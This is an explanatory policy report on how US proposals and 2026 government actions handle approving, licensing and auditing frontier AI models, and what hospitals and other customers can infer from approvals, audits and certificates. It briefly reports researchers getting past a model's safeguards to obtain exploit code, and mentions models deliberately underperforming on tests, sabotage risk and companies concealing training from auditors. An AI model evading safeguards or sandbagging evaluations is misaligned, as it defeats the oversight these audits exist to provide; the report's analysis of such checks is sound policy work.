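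An outsider who needs a 0.9 chance that a model is safe could tolerate missed deadlines in only about 15% of reviews. Even 15% may be too many, because the most capable models will probably take longest to examine and may also be the most dangerous. An outsider who knew which models had passed could still give those a 0.95 chance of being safe and treat the rest as unchecked. The NSA could make this possible by publishing a list of completed reviews without revealing its findings.

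The deadline prevents an understaffed or hostile agency from blocking a model by never finishing its review. OpenAI's plan has a similar clause, and the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up with releases. Congress could lengthen the deadline for models that showed warning signs early in the review, but it would also have to pay for enough reviewers, because extra time would not help if none were free to start.

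### Licensing the company

Jayapal's plan is the only one of the five that would license companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, which would include every leading American developer. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. The government could also revoke the charter of a company that behaved especially badly, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*.

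A hospital could learn little about safety from a company's charter, because the charter would also depend on many other things. Companies would have to recognise unions, stay out of search and social media, and give up either their AI systems or their AI infrastructure. Jayapal confirmed on 1 December that Amazon would have to divest one or the other, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress refused Amazon a charter on those grounds, a hospital would have no new reason to doubt that Amazon's models were safe. Some members of Congress might also vote to charter a company because it employed people in their districts.

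Other parts of the plan would be more informative. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. An executive could go to prison for a false certificate, and so would have a strong reason to check it first. The plan would also ban certain uses of health data, which no other proposal in the table addresses. Congress could adopt all of these measures without the charter.

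The 2023 worry that licences would protect incumbents does not fit these proposals well. Jayapal wants to break up the biggest companies, but small ones would need charters too, and her outline does not define an "AI company". The other plans more clearly exempt small firms. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. ARI's threshold is a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year spent on training.

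These exemptions spare start-ups from needing a licence, but they could still lose customers for not having one. If hospitals and insurers relied only on licensed developers, they would turn away companies too small to need a licence, including some whose models were too weak to be dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". It would be one for established companies, and the strict rule would make it more valuable. An authority could reduce the problem by letting small developers apply voluntarily for a cheap review proportionate to their risks. Otherwise, customers would need to distinguish developers that had failed to get a licence from those that had never needed one.

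### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills not enacted by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs. The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

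Some congressional proposals go further than release approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists a milder plan from Senator Mark Warner, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing and verification.

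The White House has sent mixed signals. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". In July, however, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). President Trump has since dismissed calls to slow AI down as the work of "negative forces". Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A licensing law would therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

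## The United States government's release approvals of 2026

Bills that would require release reviews are still pending in Congress, but the Trump administration began intervening in releases without such a law in June 2026. Within a month it had delayed three frontier models and then allowed all three to be released. Government experts tested at least two of them, so officials probably checked things that outsiders could not, as the third premise requires. But customers could not find out what the officials had checked, or what would have made them refuse a release.

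### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A draft he had shelved in May would have given the government 90 days with new models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose, received it.

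Section 3(c), which denies any authority for mandatory licensing, applies only to Section 3. The order does not change agencies' powers under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

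The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but customers had no official findings to compare it with.

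The Commerce Department eased its export controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable 5. He posted on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases, according to a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

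### The clearance of GPT-5.6

By then OpenAI was in a similar position, because two White House offices had asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had expected to stagger the release but not to need officials' approval for each customer. The company said this approval process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Reuters reported that Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government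 picking the customers".

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model for release, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

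A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked to "approve" Fable. Customers could not be sure whether GPT-5.6 had an approval or what any approval covered.

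### The framework nobody has published

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Six companies signed an accord with Trump later that month, but it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

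Officials have nevertheless continued to shape releases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for only a group of American organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to widen access. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep these models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Yet the British institute had tested another new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, so either the policy has exceptions or American authorities had already tested that model.

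The request to withhold models from Britain could deprive relying parties of a second opinion. The British institute had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the June launch, and its judgement did not depend on what Washington thought of Anthropic. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which cites Politico, the White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners abroad. That could justify a delay of some weeks, but not leaving the institute out altogether.

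### Is this licensing?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball argued that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary licensing regime. In *What Should Be Done*, written for Hyperdimensional in late June, he added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not give the views of OpenAI, which had a direct interest in the matter. Ball expected officials to refuse every request until they had a safety standard. Instead, they approved Fable and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, well before the framework was ready. That was better for the developers than Ball had feared, but it made the approvals harder to interpret, because officials may not have applied a settled standard.

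The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, usually disagrees with people who have worked for Trump, but its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion as Ball. The paper concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that after the June shutdown every developer knew what might happen if it turned down a "voluntary" request. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that the order could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the export controls "a standing policy tool".

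For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to export Fable and Mythos, until Lutnick's letter of 30 June said it no longer did. The critics' phrase "in effect" fits GPT-5.6 better, since no known order required OpenAI to comply with the request. In both cases officials judged models rather than companies, so "release approval" describes the practice better than "licensing".

The administration had serious security reasons. In April an early version of Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and officials worried that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could misuse such models. The order is also meant to help defenders get access, and lists rural hospitals among the critical infrastructure operators that might benefit. Ball considers the security concerns legitimate, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action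 against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both mainly object that officials acted without public rules.

### What a customer can infer

A hospital considering GPT-5.6 in July could reasonably infer that government experts had tested the model and that OpenAI had changed something as a result. This would not tell the hospital anything about its use for medication review, because the classified benchmark in the June order covers only hacking.

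Even on hacking, the approval is hard to interpret. Officials eventually let all three models go ahead, so the value of their approval as evidence of safety depends largely on the repairs they required first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 models are safe when they reach the government and that all 100 eventually go on sale. If officials get developers to fix half of the 30 unsafe ones, an approved model has a 0.85 chance of being safe, compared with 0.70 if none are fixed. A customer that needs a 0.9 chance would have to know that officials got at least 20 of the 30 fixed.

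The repair to Fable shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Anthropic trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the version the government took off the market was already well protected, and the approved version differed mainly in blocking one technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, which a hospital's software team might notice before any gain in safety. Officials may have had classified evidence of a worse problem, but then a customer would need to know whether the classifier had fixed that too.

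Delays are no easier to interpret. A day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). If the company had not explained the delay, outsiders might easily have concluded that the government had stopped the release.

### What would make an approval informative

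The government would first have to publish which risks it tests for, how dangerous a model must be to fail, and whether a pass covers later versions. It could still keep the test questions secret, as under Hassabis's plan, since some might help an attacker. Customers can use the results of a secret test if they know what it measures and what counts as passing.

Officials would also have to write down their findings in each case. A page or two could cover the version tested, the problems testers found, the developer's changes and any serious remaining doubts. The government could black out details that would help an attacker. In Fable's case, this record might have shown whether officials accepted Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same thing. ARI wants evaluation results to be public in any federal scheme. The results should include failures and unfinished reviews as well as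 passes.

The decision must also be independent of the government's other conflicts or ties with the company. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model but approves a rival's because his family has invested in the rival. If the strict authority in the earlier example decided half its cases on political grounds, and approved 90% of those whether the claims were true or false, its approval would be no stronger evidence that a claim is true than the lax authority's.

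Judges could help prevent this if developers could challenge refusals and rivals could challenge favours, but Trump's order, by its own terms, gives nobody a right enforceable in court. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It would benefit from one, but so would its customers. Even with a published testing protocol, the government would keep its export-control powers, as TechCentral points out about Hassabis's plan. A hospital that depended on an approved model would therefore still need a substitute in case officials withdrew it overnight.

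### The Pentagon's verdict on Anthropic

While the Commerce Department was approving Anthropic's models, the Pentagon was treating the company as a danger to national security. The dispute began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let the government bar contractors from using Anthropic's products.

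Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first, finding that it was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

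The majority's reasoning had little to do with whether Claude is safe for ordinary customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version, after deployment. The judges also cited tasks the model had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They did not think the law required malice by Anthropic, and they rejected its free-speech and due-process arguments.

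Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court may well agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

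Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the designation was "just because, frankly, they don't want to do the things that we need", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might refuse a task in wartime, but a hospital doesn't need Claude for either of those tasks. If the Pentagon would have designated any developer that refused them, however good its safeguards, the designation shouldn't change the hospital's 0.7.

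The worry about updates does apply to hospitals, since an update could change how a model summarises charts. But it applies to every developer that can update its models, so it gives a hospital no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic.

The dispute may even count in Anthropic's favour, as some evidence for customers that it will keep its restrictions on the use of its models. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Under pressure from competitors, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it has so far kept these two limits despite pressure from its own government.

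A hospital with a federal contract still has to take the designation seriously, because relying on Claude for work under that contract could breach it or leave the hospital without a tool it needs. The hospital should check its contract first, even if it is sure the model is safe.

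## Audits, certificates and the licensing of auditors

A government can recognise auditors, who examine developers and report what they find, instead of approving developers or models itself. A hospital might prefer this because an auditor's main job is to report, whereas the officials who cleared GPT-5.6 did not tell customers what they had checked. But the hospital still has to find out how much of the report relies on the developer's unverified claims.

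### How far an auditor can see

Audits would still be useful even if companies published everything they safely could. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can report a test result accurately but leave out the test conditions or a worse result. Its riskiest systems may be ones that only its staff use. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only the conclusions.

Even an accurate audit can mislead readers who assume that its findings about one part of a company apply to the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is well protected, while a version built for one customer has far weaker safeguards. Or the company might guard its public service carefully but store its model weights on poorly defended servers, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards. Similarly,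 a hospital would learn little about the version of ChatGPT connected to its patient records from an audit of the consumer version.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
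|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Glaring faults, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and actual practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; some training data; full safety cases; staff in several departments | Careless safety work and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
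| AAL-3 | Several years | Model weights, all training data, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

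A high level means that the auditor has good grounds for the conclusion, not that the company is safe. The conclusion could be that the company's safeguards are poor.

How well an auditor could check OpenAI's statement that it does not train on hospitals' content depends on the level. At AAL-1, the auditor would have little beyond the company's own attestations about how it trains its models, so a clean report would mostly repeat what OpenAI had already told the hospital. At AAL-2, the auditor could search part of the training data for patient records, but might miss records in the rest. The auditor would have all the data only at AAL-3.

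Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 developers make a true safety claim, 20 make a false one by mistake, and 10 are lying. All the developers with true claims get a clean report. If AAL-1 audits catch 10 of the mistakes and none of the lies, 20 developers with false claims also get clean reports, and the chance that a claim with a clean report is true is 70 out of 90, or 0.78. If AAL-2 audits catch 18 of the mistakes and three of the lies, the chance rises to 0.89. If AAL-3 audits catch 19 of the mistakes and eight of the lies, it rises to 0.96. With these numbers, a hospital that needs a chance of at least 0.9 would have to require an AAL-3 audit.

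In January 2026, however, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

One obstacle is that the auditor has to rule out training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. This means comparing what the company's chips did with what the company says they did. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this at the scale of a frontier developer. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to show that the company had not tampered with the records or the chips, and might destroy a sample of chips to check.

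Secrecy is another obstacle because a company will not hand its most valuable model to outsiders who might leak it. The non-profit OpenMined has tested software that lets evaluators examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute took part, but the tests covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, including three of the four assessors that OpenAI engaged in November. They know the practical difficulties, but they would gain work if audits became compulsory. This makes their admission that the two highest levels were out of reach more persuasive than their case for audits.

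### How a finding goes stale

A company can make an audit's findings out of date within days without retraining its model. It might change the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new source of data, or send some requests to a cheaper model. After any of these changes, a hospital that relies on the audit may be using a system the auditor never examined.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check more often the things that change faster. An auditor might review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review them again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the model's day-to-day behaviour automatically. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, and would lapse when one of them failed. The hospital would then need a live register of findings, since a report saved in its purchasing department's files could not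 show that a finding had lapsed.

AAL-2 includes a modest version of this. The auditor checks that the model it examines is the one customers get. Without that check, even a new report might describe a different model.

### Certificates and the reviews of 2026

A customer is more likely to see a certificate than an audit report. The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing its AI. A certifier checks, for example, that the organisation assesses risks, considers how its AI affects people, conducts internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

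The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could hold the certificate while selling a model that helps people make pathogens, provided it had identified the risk, dealt with it according to its own criteria and kept the proper records. The certificate covers the company rather than its models, just as the Joint Commission's certificate covers a hospital as an organisation.

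Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular products or services, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. A certificate for an office assistant does not cover a medical tool from the same company. A hospital choosing between these companies would also learn little from a certificate they all have. It might learn more if a company failed to get one, since any well-organised developer should be able to.

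Deep outside reviews are much rarer. Brundage and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In 2026, government experts tested several models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but as far as outsiders know, they concentrated on the models and their safeguards rather than on how the companies were run.

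OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors go further. They promise the sort of access that AAL-2 requires, and some of it would suit AAL-3, but a lot depends on who decides what each assessment needs. Until the assessors report their findings, a hospital can learn from the agreements only that OpenAI is willing to give them this access, which is mildly encouraging.

### Did the developer follow its rules, and are the rules any good?

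An auditor can check a developer's *compliance* with its own frontier AI framework. This is separate from the framework's *adequacy*, meaning whether it would keep the risks acceptably low. A good result on one is little evidence of the other.

A developer's framework might promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons by asking it 50 multiple-choice questions. An auditor could confirm that the developer asked all 50 before each release, and the developer would have complied fully, even though the test might be far too weak. A rival might promise three months of testing by expert biologists but release its model after ten weeks. Its auditor would have to report a violation, although its model had probably gone through the better test.

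Like SB 53's penalties, compliance audits therefore favour vague or modest frameworks. But a framework's adequacy is harder to judge than compliance with it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, calls adequacy arguably the most important thing to assess and also the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists. It recommends that regulators set minimum criteria, but says the law should require the assessments without waiting for those criteria.

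The industry group TechNet draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. During the debate in Illinois, it objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The objection has some merit even for audits of compliance, since an auditor has to decide what a vague promise means. It is much stronger for audits of adequacy, where two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same framework. But agreed standards could take a long time to develop if nobody has to try to apply any. Until then, readers would learn more from an auditor's reasons than from a verdict alone.

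A bill in the New York State Senate would have a verifier report every year on whether a developer had followed its framework and where the framework needs more clarity and detail. This goes a small way towards judging whether the framework is adequate, since the verifier could criticise a promise for being too vague to check without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

| Scheme | Who recognises the auditor | Must developers use one? | Question for the auditor | What the public sees |
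|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | No | Depends on the audit | No duty to publish audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, though the law sets qualifications | Yes, large developers, every year | Compliance | A redacted summary |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody, though the bill sets qualifications | Yes, large developers, every year | Compliance | A summary and a redacted report |
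| FRONTIER Act, assessment | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, very large developers, at least every six months | Adequacy | A summary and a redacted report |

### California recognises auditors, and Illinois requires audits

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, the work that an earlier version gave to a new AI Standards and Safety Commission. Legislators removed the commission before the bill passed, but many summaries still say that the law creates it.

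By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). It has to consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical skill, and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also work out how to suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

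SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Designation as an IVO is accreditation, not a licence, because an auditor can still work without it. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system or model. If a salesperson tells a hospital that a model is "California-verified", the hospital should ask which IVO examined it and what the IVO concluded.

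The hospital may not get to read an IVO's findings about a developer. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, but it covers the IVO's own methods, governance and funding, not those findings. If the agency takes until the deadline to finish its criteria, the first reports will not arrive before 2029. SB 813 could still help by making it easier to tell a serious auditor from a bad one, which few hospitals could do themselves.

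On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

Lawyers describe the scope of these audits slightly differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says they cover developers' compliance with the act, whereas National Law Review says they cover compliance with the developer's safety framework. The first, wider reading could include duties such as incident reporting. Neither reading requires the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough.

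State officials will receive the full audit reports, and the public, including hospitals in other states, will get redacted summaries. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to CBS News. Their support may show that they expect to pass the audits, and it may also show that they prefer being audited against their own promises to facing a stricter test that somebody else might write.

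Lawmakers in Virginia and Connecticut have also taken up independent verification. A state can influence developers everywhere if it has a few large customers or a big enough market. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

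### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The FRONTIER Act would combine registration, compliance audits and licensed assessors of adequacy in one federal scheme. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and its original cosponsors included the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill will expire on 3 January along with the other pending bills, so its successor may differ from the July text.

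Registration would apply to large developers, which the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives defines as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. These companies would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement would list names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about safety. Because the government would publish a list of registered companies, a developer could truthfully advertise itself as federally registered, but the hospital should give that claim no weight.

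Every large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had substantially followed its framework. The auditor would describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Only *very large* developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed IVO. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

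An IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It might even recommend too much, since an unnecessary recommendation would harm it less than a missing one.

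The IVO would report at least every six months, with access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Suppose it delivers a report to the developer and the Under Secretary on 1 March. The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to say in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give its opinion on whether those actions are enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

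The July text does not require the developer to publish its answer or the IVO's opinion of that answer. A hospital could read in April that an IVO had found serious weaknesses, but might not be able to find out whether the developer had fixed them.

The bill requires a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This report would go to the developer, the Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who had opted in, but the July text does not require anyone to publish it. A hospital could therefore rely for up to six months on a favourable report that the IVO had already withdrawn in private. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring the developer to mark the published report as withdrawn, without disclosing the sensitive details.

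If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if only the company's own staff used it. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

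### What "acceptable" means in the bill

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO could therefore issue a favourable report without finding that the model is safe.

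Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the IVO could call the mitigation acceptable. An equally dangerous model with benefits of only $50 billion would fail. Someone who read only the two verdicts would probably conclude that the first model was less likely to cause a disaster.

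The definition also does not require cheap improvements. If the developer of the first model could halve the danger for $1 million, its mitigation would already count as acceptable without that step. An IVO might still recommend the step, but could not claim that the definition required it.

A government can reasonably decide whether society should have a model by weighing its benefits against its risks, because no powerful model is free of risk and refusing a useful one means losing its benefits. This approach suits relying parties less well, since an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster cares mainly about the 1% chance of one and receives little of the $200 billion. The IVO could serve both by publishing its estimate of the danger separately from its estimate of the benefits. Both estimates would be very uncertain, but readers could see whether a favourable verdict came from strong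 safeguards or from high expected benefits.

### Who would do the work, and who would pay them?

No public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, was comfortable keeping the bill's audit requirement, pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms.

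Didech's answer works better for checking compliance than for judging adequacy. An accounting firm knows how to check whether a company held a promised meeting and kept minutes. It is less likely to know whether a model deliberately did badly on a test. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. This would help a small organisation but would not increase the number of specialists.

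The bill takes a more cautious approach to the shortage by delaying the duty to hire an IVO. For very large developers, the duty would begin one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. That avoids a rush to approve weak auditors. But if no organisation met the standard, the duty would never begin, and the most capable developers would face only the annual compliance audit.

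Money should not be the main obstacle for developers. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. One million dollars is a ten-thousandth of the spending that would make a developer "very large" under the bill. The government has far less to spend. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which would pay for at most 15 AAL-2 audits if CAISI did nothing else. The think tank argues that mandatory vetting needs a properly funded CAISI even if private IVOs do the testing, presumably because someone has to be able to judge the quality of their work.

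If developers pay, however, their auditors have a reason to please them. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for compliance audits. The Act would leave the detailed conflict rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, but the developer would choose which IVO to hire. A ban on result-based fees stops outright bribes, but an auditor may still favor a developer in the hope of being hired again the next year.

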